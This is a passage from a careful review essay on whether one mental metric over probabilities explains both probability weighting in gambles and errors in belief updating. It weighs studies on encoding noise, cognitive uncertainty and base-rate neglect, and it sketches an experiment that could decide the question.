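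The crossover is less dependable. Only capacity and length had significant positive correlations both between the tasks and between the sessions of each task. Since the crossover had one between the tasks, it must have lacked one between the sessions of at least one task. With 12 measures, a correlation of 0.23 in a sample of 75 could also easily arise by chance.

The experiment makes it unlikely that people carry the same slope from one task to the other, but it can't rule out a modest link. In a sample of this size, a true correlation of 0.2 would fail to reach significance about half the time. If the slope is also noisy from day to day, the experiment could miss an even stronger correlation.

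The stronger result for capacity doesn't help Hobson much, because capacity is like the number of marks that fit on a ruler, while a metric is like their spacing. Two people could have the same capacity and very different curves. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't measure the noise on the internal scale directly, so they used the noise in people's prices and dot estimates as stand-ins. They leave open whether capacity is the same in both tasks or only correlated.

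The two tasks also didn't require anyone to revise a belief. The paper's closest evidence on belief revision comes from two monkeys in an earlier study by Yang and Shadlen. The monkeys responded to evidence roughly in proportion to its log odds, as they should, but their response stopped at a limit when the evidence was conclusive. The limits were equivalent to probabilities of 15% and 81% for one monkey, and 30% and 64% for the other. This looks like the clipping in the bounded log-odds model. It's also what one would expect from an animal that uses the correct metric for evidence up to a limit, rather than an intermediate metric throughout.

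### The same gamble as a movement

*Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task* (Wu, Delgado and Maloney, 2009) found a more dramatic difference between tasks. In the motor task, participants had to touch a rectangle on a screen very quickly, and won money if they hit it. Fast movements are imprecise, so the chance of winning depends on the rectangle's size. An experimenter who knows how precise a participant is can therefore make a rectangle equivalent to a particular gamble, such as a 40% chance of $36.

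Wu and colleagues found that people gave small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little when choosing between ordinary gambles, but the same people did the opposite when choosing between movements. The researchers found no systematic difference between the tasks in how people valued the money.

The supporting information (Wu, 2009) lists 120 pairs of gambles, and one set shows how the two curves lead to different choices. At one end of the set, people chose between a 96% chance of $30 and an 80% chance of $36. At the other end, the amounts were the same but the chances were 24% and 20%, a quarter as large. The two options in each pair have the same average payoff. An agent with the halfway metric and Tversky and Kahneman's power of 0.88 for money takes the safer option when the chances are high and the riskier one when they are low. An agent with a strong enough S-shaped curve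 does the reverse.

If both curves are real, neither Hobson's conjecture nor any other theory with a single curve per person can be right. But there is reason for caution because none of the 120 pairs includes a probability below 20% or above 96%, so the shape of the curve near the ends depends largely on Prelec's formula. That formula has only one adjustable number for probability and always crosses the diagonal at about 37%. If someone gives too much weight to large probabilities, the fitted curve must therefore show them giving too little to small ones.

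The participants also had to know how often they would hit each rectangle. With an ordinary gamble, the experimenter states the probability. With a movement, a mistake about one's own aim would look like a distorted weight even if the person weighted probabilities correctly. (Ordering tasks can't reveal a distortion at all. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* points out that people who choose between targets with equal rewards only need to know which one they are more likely to hit, and any rising curve preserves that order.)

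The reversal doesn't appear in every movement task, either. *Threat affects risk preferences in movement decision making* reports an experiment with arm movements and whole-body leaning. In both tasks, the typical participant gave small probabilities too much weight, as people do with ordinary gambles. When participants leaned while standing at a height, they gave small probabilities even more weight. So movement alone doesn't reverse the curve, but a person's curve can change with fear, which is also a problem for the idea of a fixed metric.

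### Learning the odds from experience

People also seem to treat rare events differently depending on how they learn about them. When people read that a gamble has a 5% chance of a prize, they usually act as if the chance were larger. When they learn the chance by trying the gamble many times, they tend to act as if it were smaller. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap. According to Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, there is clear evidence that some form of the gap exists, but its causes and exact nature are still unclear.

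Luck could explain part of this. Someone who tries the gamble ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing the prize. Ignoring the prize is then a sensible response to what they saw and doesn't require any distortion of probability. To study a metric in this setting, a researcher would have to compare people's choices with the frequencies they experienced, not the true probabilities.

People may also choose without forming a probability, in which case a metric over probabilities can't distort their decision. They could keep a running average of what each option paid, or remember a few past results and go with those. Zhang and colleagues left choices from experience out of their study for this reason.

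Barron and Yechiam (2009) measured choices and judgements in the same experiment, and their result is harder to reconcile with the conjecture. People chose as if a rare event mattered too little, yet overestimated its probability when asked. If choice and belief drew on the same internal number, the errors should have gone in the same direction. The conjecture could survive if people's choices came from remembered payoffs and only their judgements came from a sense of probability, but then it would apply to fewer decisions, because most everyday risks, such as being late for work, don't come with stated odds as a lottery ticket does.

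### Is there a general tendency to be biased?

Another way to look for a common cause is to give many people tests for several different biases and see whether those who do badly on one also do badly on others. Factor analysis, a statistical method for inferring a few hidden traits from many scores, can then estimate how much of the variation in scores a single trait would explain.

In *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015) tested 243 students for seven biases, including base-rate neglect, overconfidence and anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate). All but one of the tests gave reasonably consistent scores, yet the correlations between biases were below 0.20. They concluded that one general factor of rationality is implausible. In *Econographics*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues measured 21 economic behaviours, such as attitudes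 to risk, patience and overconfidence, in 1,000 Americans, and found that six components could summarise these behaviours.

Neither result refutes Hobson, whose conjecture links two specific errors and doesn't claim that all biases have one cause. A single metric over probabilities has nothing to do with patience or anchoring, and a battery with one score for each bias is a poor test of the link between the two errors.

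The main difficulty is the sign of the correlation between errors in gambling and errors in updating. A general tendency to make mistakes, whether from low effort, poor arithmetic or the uncertainty about one's own answers that Enke and Graeber study, should make the same people worse at both. The conjecture predicts the opposite. If each person uses one metric for both tasks, but people differ in where theirs lies between the metric that is correct for gambling and the one that is correct for evidence, the worst gamblers should be the best judges of evidence about improbable claims.

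## Could one noisy mental code for probability explain the biases?

People may make these errors because they store probabilities in a noisy mental code and then sensibly correct for the imprecision. That correction would make small probabilities look too large and large ones too small, even without a warped sense of distance. If so, people with the noisiest codes should be worst at both gambling and judging beliefs, whereas Hobson's conjecture predicts the opposite correlation.

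### Why a sensible correction creates a bias

Suppose someone saw a forecast of 10% and remembers it only roughly, with a typical error of 10 percentage points. They also know from experience that such forecasts centre on 50% and typically lie 20 points away from it. A memory of 10% is then more likely to come from a forecast somewhat above 10% than from one somewhat below, because the higher forecasts are more common. If the errors and the forecasts both follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives the memory a weight of 20²/(20² + 10²), or 0.8, and the usual forecast gets the rest:

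0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%

By the same calculation, a memory of 90% becomes a best guess of 82%. These guesses are biased but more accurate than the raw memories, with a typical error of about 9 points instead of 10. The correction is larger when memory is worse. If the typical error of memory were 20 points, a memory of 10% would become a best guess of 30%.

Someone who reads 10% as 18% will pay too much for a 10% chance of a prize. They will also draw the wrong conclusion from evidence. If a claim has a prior probability of 10% and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, the correct posterior is 31%, but they will arrive at 47%. They weigh the evidence correctly and the whole error comes from the prior, so this is base-rate neglect, not the over-updating that Hobson's metric would produce. The error would also disappear if the memory were perfect, while an agent with a warped metric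 makes mistakes even without noise.

### A code with its own metric

Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, develop this idea into a general model. The mind turns a probability p into an internal signal m:

m = F(p) + noise

The noise follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation, σ, everywhere on the internal scale. F is any smooth function that rises with p. Where F is steep, nearby probabilities produce clearly different signals, so the person can tell them apart. The person then combines the signal with a prior, their sense of how common each probability is, and estimates p as the average of the possibilities.

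The distance |F(p) − F(q)| is a metric, and dividing it by σ shows how easily the person can tell p from q. The slope of F at p, divided by σ, is the encoding precision at p, and it plays the same role as the stretching factor in the family of metrics above. If precision is U-shaped (high near 0% and 100% and low in the middle), the metric stretches the ends of the scale. If precision also rises less sharply towards the ends than it would under log odds, the metric is intermediate in Hobson's sense. Encoding precision is therefore the closest thing to his metric that anyone has tried to measure.

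This model uses the metric differently from the agent described earlier, who reads weights straight off a warped scale. Here, people turn the signal back into a probability before using it, so without noise they would get the right answer whatever the shape of F. The equation that tied errors in choice to errors in updating therefore no longer applies.

### Three sources of bias

When the noise is small, Tong and colleagues show that the average error splits into three parts.

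Regression from the boundary happens because the scale stops at 0 and 1. Suppose the code is uniform, F(p) = p, with noise of 10 percentage points, and all probabilities are equally common. A signal of 0 can only have come from a probability of 0 or more, and the average of those possibilities, weighted by likelihood, is 8%. The pull away from the boundary is strongest near 0 and 1 and fades toward the middle.

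Likelihood repulsion pushes estimates away from the parts of the scale with the most precise coding. Suppose the code is log odds, with noise of 0.5. The signal for 10% is one standard deviation from the signals for 6% and 15%, so the plausible probabilities stretch further above 10% than below it. With a flat prior, the average error is approximately

2σ²p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

At 10% the error is 3.6 points, so the person reads 10% as 13.6% on average. The error is zero at 0%, 50% and 100%, which gives the inverse-S shape.

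Prior attraction pulls estimates towards common probabilities, as in the example of the forecast. The pull is weaker where the code is more precise.

Away from the ends, the sizes of the last two parts are

repulsion = slope of 1/J

attraction = (1/J) × slope of ln(prior)

where J is the square of the encoding precision.

We can't tell from average answers alone how much each part contributes. If we keep the log-odds code but replace the flat prior with one proportional to p²(1 − p)², which peaks at 50%, the attraction is exactly as large as the repulsion. If we also halve σ², the average error returns to what it was with the flat prior, at every probability. Two people could therefore have the same weighting curve, one because of a noisy code and the other because of a more precise code and a stronger prior. They would differ only in how much their answers vary from one trial to the next.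 At 50%, the typical variation would be about 12 percentage points for the first person and 9 for the second. This is why Tong and colleagues fit their model to individual answers instead of averages.

They also derive the prediction that precision must be U-shaped if the weighting curve is an inverse S. They reason that a uniform code produces no repulsion, and that regression from the boundary gives the wrong shape because it is strongest at 0% and 100%, where the weighting curve has no error. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because even with a uniform code, a prior with a hump in the middle can pull estimates inwards and produce much of the same distortion. The evidence that the error vanishes at 0% and 100% also comes partly from formulas for the weighting curve that force it to vanish there.

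If the prediction is right, it also narrows down the family of metrics. For an agent with parameter a, the repulsion is proportional to (p(1 − p))^(2a − 1) × (1 − 2p). With the halfway metric, a = 1/2, this is a linear pull towards 50% that doesn't weaken near 0% or 100%. The repulsion fades near those ends only if a is above 1/2. So if repulsion alone produces the inverse-S curve, the code must be closer to log odds than the halfway metric is.

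### What the data reveal about the code

To find the shape of the code, Tong and colleagues let it take almost any form. They divided the scale into 200 points and estimated F and the prior separately at each, with a penalty for jagged curves. On three existing datasets, they compared this flexible model with versions that fixed the code in advance.

The first contains 86 people's judgements of the proportion of black or white dots. The flexible model recovered a U-shaped code with sharp peaks near 0% and 100%, and most of the bias came from repulsion. The version with a uniform code fitted poorly near the ends. Among the versions with a fixed formula, a log-odds code that levels off near the ends,

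F(p) = ln((p + β)/(1 − p + β))

did better than one that doesn't. If β is 0, this is the ordinary log-odds scale. If β is 0.05, a small step at 1% is about 5 times as long as an equal step at 50%, roughly as under the halfway metric. So in this task plain differences and full log odds both lost to something in between, which is what Hobson would have hoped to see.

Tong and colleagues suggest that such a code could come from how people perceive quantities. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference in quantity that people notice is roughly proportional to the quantity, as if they stored its logarithm. If people store the numbers of black and white dots this way and then subtract one stored value from the other, the result is a log-odds scale. The small constant β appears because the code for each number has to level off near zero. This explanation works well for dots, but a printed percentage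 doesn't contain two quantities to count.

The second dataset contains the prices that 75 people put on gambles, and the third contains 187,150 choices between gambles by 153 people. The recovered code was U-shaped in both, and the flexible model fitted best. The uniform code did worst on the choices.

For gamble prices, only one of the two scores that Tong and colleagues use supports their ranking of the models. The other, the corrected Akaike criterion, should penalise a model for each extra parameter. They count 406 parameters for the flexible model and describe this as conservative. But the formula doesn't work when a model has more parameters than a person has trials, and nobody priced more than 330 gambles. For a person with 330 trials, the formula as printed gives the flexible model a bonus of about 3,500 points and the uniform code a penalty of about 1,100. The same problem affects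 24 of the people who judged dots. The remaining score avoids it by measuring how well each model predicts answers left out of the fitting. The flexible model also does better on that score, so the ranking probably holds.

Another weakness of the prices is that Tong and colleagues had to assume a formula for utility to convert each one into a probability weight. Someone who is unsure what $50 is worth to them will give varying prices, and the model may treat part of this variation as noise in the code for probability.

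### Do people use the same code in every task?

In their appendix, Tong and colleagues compare the recovered curves across tasks. The prior has a single hump for gamble prices, a sharp peak near 50% for dots, and a U shape for choices, but precision is U-shaped in every task.

A noisy code could reconcile a common metric with some of the evidence against it. People's distortions of probability change from task to task, which is hard to explain if a fixed metric produces them directly. But if the distortions depend on both a code and a prior, the code could stay the same while changes in the prior alter the distortions.

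But the appendix compares group medians, and two curves can both be U-shaped without being the same metric. One might make a step at 1% three times as long as a step at 50%, and the other fifteen times as long. All 75 people who priced gambles also judged dots, so it would be possible to fit one code per person to both tasks and check whether the predictions get worse than with separate fits. Tong and colleagues fitted the tasks separately, and they don't report whether people with an unusual code for dots also have an unusual code for gambles. Their data for both tasks come from the experiment that tested the bounded log-odds model, discussed in the previous section, so these results are a new analysis of the same data, not an independent replication.

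The appendix also shows that the gamble prices are weaker evidence about the code than the choices are. When Tong and colleagues forced the code to be uniform, the model could still fit the prices moderately well by using a heavily distorted prior to make up for the missing repulsion, but it couldn't fit the choices this way.

None of the tasks involved updating a belief. People read probabilities from a display or used stated probabilities in gambles, so the case for a shared code does not extend to weighing evidence, which is half of Hobson's conjecture.

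### When common probabilities change

If the prior can change while the code stays fixed, showing people an unusual mix of probabilities should change their errors in a predictable way. Tong and colleagues tested this on 26 new participants, who judged dots in a long series of displays. Most of the proportions clustered around two peaks, one on each side of 50%.

Estimates moved towards the nearer peak, so people overestimated proportions just below a peak and underestimated those just above it. The prior recovered from their answers had two peaks in the right places, and precision was still U-shaped. The bounded log-odds model can't reproduce this pattern because it has only one anchor.

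The ranking of the models is less certain. The flexible model did best when Tong and colleagues treated answers as points on a continuous scale, but worst when they sorted the same answers into 200 narrow bins. They can't fully explain the reversal, though they point out that the two-peaked prior and the U-shaped code appeared either way. A few hundred trials with two peaks didn't give the group a two-peaked code. But the experiment doesn't show that each person's code stayed the same, because nobody measured these 26 people's codes before they saw the unusual displays.

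That result matters because another theory predicts that the code will adapt. Frydman and Jin (2023), in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, start from efficient coding, the principle that the brain should spend its limited precision on the values it meets most often. In their model, a group of n cells represents a probability. Each cell is either on or off, and the chance that it is on is

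θ(p) = sin²(πG(p)/2)

where G(p) is the share of the probabilities a person expects to meet that lie below p. This rule makes the number of active cells as informative about p as possible.

The distance between two probabilities is then proportional to |G(p) − G(q)|, the share of expected probabilities that lie between them. If the probabilities people expect have a density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), the rule simplifies to θ(p) = p. Each cell is then on with exactly the probability it represents, and an efficient brain would have the halfway metric. Frydman and Jin cite evidence that people encounter extreme probabilities more often than intermediate ones, including a count of probability phrases in English.

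On this theory each person has one metric at a time, but it changes with experience. The theory also predicts, surprisingly, that estimates should move away from common values when precision is proportional to the prior, because the repulsion from those values is then exactly twice as large as the attraction towards them. In the dot experiment, however, estimates moved towards common values.

Frydman and Jin's own results suggest the opposite. In their second experiment, they got some people used to middling probabilities and others used to extreme ones, then asked both groups to price gambles for $25. In the middle of the scale, an extra percentage point of probability raised the price by $0.26 in the group used to middling probabilities and by $0.17 in the other group. If the code were fixed, a prior concentrated in the middle should have pulled the first group's estimates together there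 and made their prices less sensitive to probability. Codes may adapt faster to printed numbers than to dots, or the two methods of changing people's expectations may work differently. An experiment that used both tasks with the same people could test these explanations, but until someone runs it, we don't know how stable the code is.

Their first experiment measured precision more directly, without any gambles. They showed 800 people pairs of fractions that were always two percentage points apart, and asked which was larger. People were right 72.3% of the time when both fractions were between 20% and 80%, and 2.6 percentage points more often when both were below 20% or both above 80%. They also answered about a tenth of a second faster near the ends of the scale.

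This is the direction expected from a U-shaped code, but the effect is very small. If the noise is the same everywhere on the internal scale, these figures mean that a two-point step near the ends is only about 13% longer than one in the middle. Under the halfway metric, steps between 2% and 20% are on average about 1.7 times as long as steps between 20% and 80%, so accuracy near the ends should have been about 84%. Careless answers would hide part of the difference. People may also have compared the fractions by arithmetic, since all denominators in the main trials were 25 or 50, although Frydman and Jin mixed in other fractions to discourage this. Even so, the most direct measurement gives an intermediate metric much closer to plain differences than the curves from gambles suggest.

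### Other kinds of noise

Several other theories also produce compressed probabilities, but they disagree about whether there is a metric behind them.

Khaw, Li and Woodford, whose work Tong and colleagues group with the bounded log-odds model, assume that people encode probabilities as log odds, with noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the prior is a bell curve in log odds with standard deviation s, the best estimate of the log odds is on average a straight-line function of the true log odds, with a slope of s²/(s² + σ²). Zhang and Maloney fitted this kind of line to many datasets. If the noise is as large as the spread of the prior, the slope is 0.5. This theory therefore has one metric, log odds, which is the correct one for evidence. A person who used it would neglect base rates because of the noise, but would have no reason to overreact to new evidence about improbable claims.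 In a later version, according to Frydman and Jin, people also represent an amount of money less precisely when they are less likely to win it. Part of the apparent distortion of probability would then come from how people represent money.

In the boundary accounts of Fennell and Baddeley (2012) and of Bedi, de Hollander and Ruff (2025), the code is unbiased, and noise near the ends of the scale can only push estimates inwards. Tong and colleagues test this idea with a uniform code, so the metric is the plain difference between probabilities, which is the right one for gambles. On this account, the tasks share a source of noise and a scale with two ends. The account fits the finding that adding a boundary at 50% changed people's prices for identical gambles, which a U-shaped code doesn't explain by itself, but it fits the dot data poorly near 0% and 100%. The boundary account and the U-shaped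 code could both be partly right, since boundary regression is also one of the three parts of the bias in the general model.

The computer scientist Fintan Costello and the mathematical physicist Paul Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, do without an internal scale. In their theory, people estimate a probability by counting examples in memory, and they misread each example with some small probability d. An event that occurred in a share p of the examples then gets an average estimate of

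(1 − 2d)p + d

If d is 0.1, people estimate 10% as 18% and 90% as 82%, like the person who half-remembered a forecast, but without a prior or any correction. Rare events seem more common than they are because there are more non-examples to misread as examples than examples to misread as non-examples.

This theory has a neat consequence. For any two events A and B, probability theory requires

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

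Misreading adds d to two of the added terms and two of the subtracted terms, so the d's cancel and people's estimates should satisfy the equation on average, even though each estimate is biased. Costello and Watts found averages close to zero. The distortions from an inverse-S curve generally wouldn't cancel. Suppose A and B each have a 10% chance and can't both happen. If people reported the halfway metric's weights as their estimates, the sum would be 0.205 + 0.205 − 0 − 0.295, or about 0.12.

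The theory implies a single source of noise and no metric. It applies most naturally to events people have experienced. It is less clear what people would count when an experimenter tells them that a gamble pays off 10% of the time.

### Asking people how sure they are

With all of these theories, researchers infer noise from people's answers. In *Cognitive uncertainty*, the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber instead asked people about it directly. In experiments with more than 3,000 people, participants priced gambles, updated beliefs about which bag a ball came from, or forecast economic figures such as stock returns. After each answer, they said how certain they were that the best answer was close to theirs. "Close" meant within 50 cents for gambles and within one percentage point for beliefs. Cognitive uncertainty is 100% minus the stated certainty.

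Uncertain people gave answers that depended less on the true probabilities. The table gives the slopes for the main experiments. A slope of 1 means no compression if people value money in proportion to its amount.

| Slope | No uncertainty | 50% uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a gamble, as a share of the prize, against its probability | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Stated belief against the correct belief | 0.71 | 0.50 |
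| Weight on the prior (α) | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Weight on the evidence (β) | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Enke and Graeber found the same pattern when they compared stock market forecasts with historical frequencies. In all three tasks, the slope fell steadily from the least to the most uncertain quarter of answers.

The averages in the column for no uncertainty are still compressed, although the median gamble price in this group showed almost no compression. Some of the compression in the averages must come from a minority of people who claimed to be certain but were far off. The same kind of minority complicates the results from Oprea's riskless gambles.

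To test whether difficulty causes compression, Enke and Graeber made the problems harder without changing the correct answers. In some treatments, people had to work out each probability from an expression such as 7 × 6/2 − 11. This raised cognitive uncertainty by 45% for gambles and 48% for updating, and answers in both tasks moved closer to the middle. A two-stage version of the problems had similar effects. So the weighting curve, base-rate neglect and conservatism aren't fixed features of a person. These results fit a fixed metric only if hard arithmetic adds compression of its own.

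The theory also explains why people respond less to several weak clues than to one clue of the same total strength. Two blue balls and one red ball provide the same evidence as one blue ball, but people felt less sure of their answer and changed their beliefs less after seeing the three balls than after seeing the single ball.

These results show a common pattern in people's answers and make a common cause likely, but they don't show that the cause is a mental code for probability. Enke and Graeber deliberately place the noise in the final decision, because people might be unsure about the probability, their own tastes or how to do the calculation. They also note that occasional random answers would fit their equation equally well. Their estimates of the point towards which answers move also differ by task, at 0.52 for beliefs and 0.40 to 0.43 for gambles.

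The study also doesn't show whether the people who compress most in gambles also compress most in updating, because different people did the two tasks. But everyone forecast the stock market, which provides some indirect evidence. Cognitive uncertainty about the forecast correlated at 0.19 with uncertainty about gambles and at 0.35 with uncertainty about updating. When people faced the same gamble or updating problem twice, their uncertainty on the two occasions correlated at about 0.7. So people seem to carry some of their uncertainty from one kind of problem to another, but much of it depends on the problem.

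The range of priors in Enke and Graeber's experiment is the most useful part of the design for Hobson's conjecture, though they use it for a different purpose. The priors ran from 1% to 99%, so some participants did start very near the ends of the scale before seeing evidence. The fitted weights give an idea of how they responded. Suppose someone reports no uncertainty, starts from a prior of 1%, and sees one ball with a likelihood ratio of 1.86, the weakest evidence in the experiment. The correct answer is 1.8%. Leaving out a small constant, the weights imply an answer of about 5%, but they also imply an answer of 4% with no evidence at all. Most of what looks like a large overreaction to the ball therefore comes from the prior, as it would with a noisy code, and the ball adds only one percentage point.

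This calculation can't refute an intermediate metric, because the regression assumes that evidence has the same weight at every prior, and the conjecture predicts that the weight varies. Enke and Graeber's data are public, so anyone could estimate the weight separately for priors of 1%, 50% and 99%.

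## What experiment would decide the question?

To test the single-metric hypothesis, researchers have to measure gambling and updating in the same people. Enke and Graeber didn't do this, and nobody seems to have done it with priors far from 50%. A comment under Hobson's post proposes a simple test of updating, which is a good start but needs several corrections.

### A pack of two-sided cards

The test proposed under *Probability space has 2 metrics* uses a pack of cards. Some are blue on both sides, and the rest are red on one side and blue on the other. The experimenter draws a card at random and shows one side, which is blue. A card with two blue sides always shows blue and a mixed card shows blue half the time, so the likelihood ratio is 2 whatever the proportion of each kind in the pack. A Bayesian's log odds that the card has two blue sides therefore always rise by ln 2, or about 0.69.

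The conjecture predicts larger moves in log odds when the pack is mostly one type of card. With the halfway metric, the log odds would rise by 0.71 in a 50:50 pack and by 1.60 in a pack where 90% of the cards have two blue sides.

The comment suggests letting people bet on the colour of the hidden side before and after they see the first one, but this would spoil the test. In a 50:50 pack, the hidden side has a 75% chance of being blue before anyone sees the card, because a mixed card may be lying with its red side up. After a blue side appears, the chance falls to 67%. People should bet on the type of card instead.

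The experimenter also has to pick the side at random and accept that it will sometimes be red. Every card has a blue side, so deliberately showing a blue one provides no evidence. *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities* stresses that the answers to such puzzles depend on how one obtains the information.

Even with clear rules, many participants would probably not treat a blue side as evidence. A well-known puzzle uses three cards, one black on both sides, one white on both sides and one with a side of each color. If a card drawn at random shows black, the other side is black with probability 2/3. *Bertrand's box paradox* reports that 35 of 53 psychology students answered 1/2, and only 3 answered 2/3. According to Falk (2008), most people who try such puzzles treat the two remaining options as equally likely.

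Fox and Levav (2004), in *Partition–Edit–Count*, explain this as a counting strategy. People divide the situation into equally likely cases, cross out those that the evidence eliminates, and count the rest. In one experiment, the experimenter shuffled five cards, including an ace, and dealt two to the participant and three to himself. He then looked at his cards and turned over two that weren't the ace. He can always find two such cards, so the probability that he holds the ace stays at 3/5, but most participants said 1/3. In a second experiment, 66% said 1/3 when he turned the cards over, and 48% when he only pointed to them.

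In the proposed test, seeing a blue side doesn't eliminate any card, so people who count cards wouldn't change their probabilities, whatever the pack contained. If the experimenter told them to count blue sides instead, anyone who can divide would get the right answer without relying on a sense of distance. In a pack with 90 two-blue cards and 10 mixed ones, for example, 180 of the 190 blue sides belong to two-blue cards.

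Bags of coloured balls avoid most of these problems. Suppose one bag is two-thirds blue and the other is two-thirds red. The likelihood ratio in favour of the first bag is 2 for a blue ball and 1/2 for a red ball, so the experimenter can present evidence for either bag.

### Why larger moves are not enough

Other errors can produce larger moves at extreme priors. The table shows how four people would respond to a 90% prior for the first bag. The second uses the halfway metric, the third calculates the correct posterior but multiplies its log odds by 0.7 when answering, and the fourth gives the prior only 60% of its proper weight.

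| | After a blue ball | After a red ball | Gap in log odds | Gap if the prior is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 94.7% | 81.8% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Single metric (a = 1/2) | 97.8% | 77.4% | 2.57 | 1.41 |
| Compressed answer | 88.3% | 74.1% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Base-rate neglect | 88.2% | 65.1% | 1.39 | 1.39 |

After a red ball, all three people who make errors end up with probabilities that are too low, and the one with the single metric is closest to Bayes' rule. Evidence for an unlikely claim is the mirror image of this case. So if a pack contained few two-blue cards, each of these errors would produce the larger moves that the comment describes as a sign of a single metric.

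An experiment could give people evidence for a claim they already consider likely. Someone who uses a single metric would tend to raise their probability by more than Bayes' rule prescribes, though they might not if k, the constant that converts evidence into distance, is small. Someone who doesn't use a single metric would also overshoot if they overreact to all evidence.

The gap between the two answers is a better measure. Base-rate neglect shifts both answers by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the gap. General overreaction and compression in log odds each change the gap by the same factor at every prior. The halfway metric makes the gap 1.8 times as wide at a prior of 90% as at 50%.

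Researchers need at least two priors and evidence in both directions to calculate these gaps. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* points out that with one known prior and one piece of evidence, it is mathematically impossible to tell whether someone misjudged the prior or the evidence.

The gap can still mislead if people pull their answers towards 50% in plain probability. Suppose the person with the halfway metric reports a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on their belief and 20% on one half. The gap is then about 1.1 at both priors, so it no longer shows the effect of the metric.

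Researchers can test whether people distort only their final answers by leading them to the same correct posterior from different priors. For example, a likelihood ratio of 1/9 takes a prior of 50% to 10%, and a likelihood ratio of 2 takes a prior of 5.3% to 10%. If people distort only their final answers, the two answers should be equal. Under the halfway metric, the answers are 5.5% and 15.5%.

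Holt and Smith (2009), in *An update on Bayesian updating*, varied how extreme the prior was. Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues (2013) summarise the results in *Subjective Bayesian Beliefs*. People's answers were consistent with Bayes' rule when the prior was close to 50%. When the prior was further from 50%, they overestimated low posteriors. They overestimated the same posterior by a much larger proportion when the prior was low, which a distortion of final answers can't explain.

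The conjecture and base-rate neglect both predict a difference in this direction, and base-rate neglect gives answers of 10% and 26% in the example above. High posteriors would be more informative, because a single metric makes people's answers too high there and base-rate neglect makes them too low. According to the summary, people overweight high posteriors as well, but "overweight" is probably a slip for "underweight", because elsewhere Antoniou and colleagues report that Holt and Smith saw a resemblance to ordinary probability weighting, which underweights high probabilities.

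The order of distortion and updating also matters. Base-rate neglect distorts the prior before the update, while a compressed answer distorts the result after it. *Coherent Distorted Beliefs* (2023) proves that only one family of continuous distortions gives the same result in either order when the evidence rules out some possibilities. These distortions raise each probability to a power, multiply it by a fixed weight and rescale the results to sum to 1. Drawing a ball from one of the two bags rules out neither bag, so the order generally matters even for this family, and researchers should fit models with the distortion before and after the update.

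### Measuring beliefs without measuring attitudes to risk

Bets used to measure people's beliefs also reflect their attitudes to risk. Antoniou and colleagues had 111 people at the University of Durham make 20 choices between lotteries with known probabilities. The participants also bet on which of two boxes of dice the experimenter had used. They placed £3 with each of 19 imaginary bookmakers offering different odds, and the odds at which they switched their bet from one box to the other gave an indication of their beliefs.

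When Antoniou and colleagues assumed that participants didn't mind risk, they inferred beliefs fairly close to Bayes' rule, and exactly right when the correct answer was 60%. But the lottery choices showed that participants disliked risk, and when the researchers accounted for this, the inferred beliefs were much too close to 50%. A cautious person tends to bet on the likelier box even when it pays poorly, so their bets look like those of a less cautious person with a stronger belief.

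Of the published tests that are easy to find, the one by Antoniou and colleagues comes closest, because the same people did both tasks. The weighting curve from the lotteries couldn't explain participants' departures from Bayes' rule. However, the prior was always 50%, and the researchers used the curve to translate bets into beliefs, not to predict how far beliefs would move.

The comment under Hobson's post also suggests using the weighting curve to recover beliefs from bets. Some correction is necessary because, if a perfect Bayesian bets according to the halfway metric's weights, the log odds implied by the bets rise by only 0.44 when the prior is 50% and 0.40 when it is 90%. But the curve is hardest to measure near 0% and 100%, where the test most needs accurate estimates of beliefs.

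It's better to have people compare a bet on the bag with a lottery. The experimenter asks what value of p would make a participant equally happy with a lottery that pays $10 with probability p and a bet that pays $10 if the ball came from the first bag. The prize is the same, so its utility cancels out. If people weight stated probabilities and their own beliefs in the same way, the weighting cancels out too. Holt and Smith used such a procedure, which doesn't depend on assumptions about risk aversion.

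Its main weakness is that mistakes cost participants almost nothing. A computer usually picks the lottery's chance at random, and the participant gets the lottery only if that chance is higher than the p they stated. Someone who believes 97.8% but answers 94.7% then loses about half a cent on average, even though the gap between those two numbers is the whole difference between the halfway metric and Bayes' rule. Antoniou and colleagues also warn of weak incentives and possible confusion. A series of direct choices, with lotteries close to each person's expected answer, would make careful answers worth more.

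People may also report probabilities inaccurately even when they know the true ones. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found that stated beliefs can be more concentrated than the true distribution, and suggested that this could explain conservatism. The experiment should include some questions that require no updating, so researchers can measure reporting errors separately.

The payments also matter, because if a participant earns more when the first bag is the right one, a blue ball is good news as well as evidence. *Belief updating* describes an experiment where some treatments pay a larger bonus for one outcome, so that researchers can compare how the same person responds to good and bad news. This experiment would only need to pay participants the same amount whichever bag is the right one.

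### Using gambles to predict updates

Each participant would do the gambles and the updating problems on different days. The order would be random, because people in Antoniou and colleagues' experiment were more averse to risk when the gambles came first. The gambles should vary both prizes and probabilities, as Gonzalez and Wu's did, so that researchers can estimate each person's weighting curve w.

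Under the single-metric hypothesis, the same curve gives the person's posterior after evidence whose likelihood ratio has the logarithm λ:

w(posterior) = w(prior) + kλ

Researchers would take w from the gambles and estimate k from updates that start at 50%. They could then predict the updates that start at 10% and 90% without adjusting anything else. They should compare these predictions with those of two other models: a curve fitted to half of the person's updates and tested on the other half, and a model with base-rate neglect and conservatism but no metric. All three models should allow for the same reporting errors.

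They should also predict each person's updates from a randomly chosen stranger's gambles. Most people have an inverse-S curve, so even a stranger's curve might predict fairly well. The conjecture is about individuals, so a person's own gambles should predict their updates better than a stranger's do.

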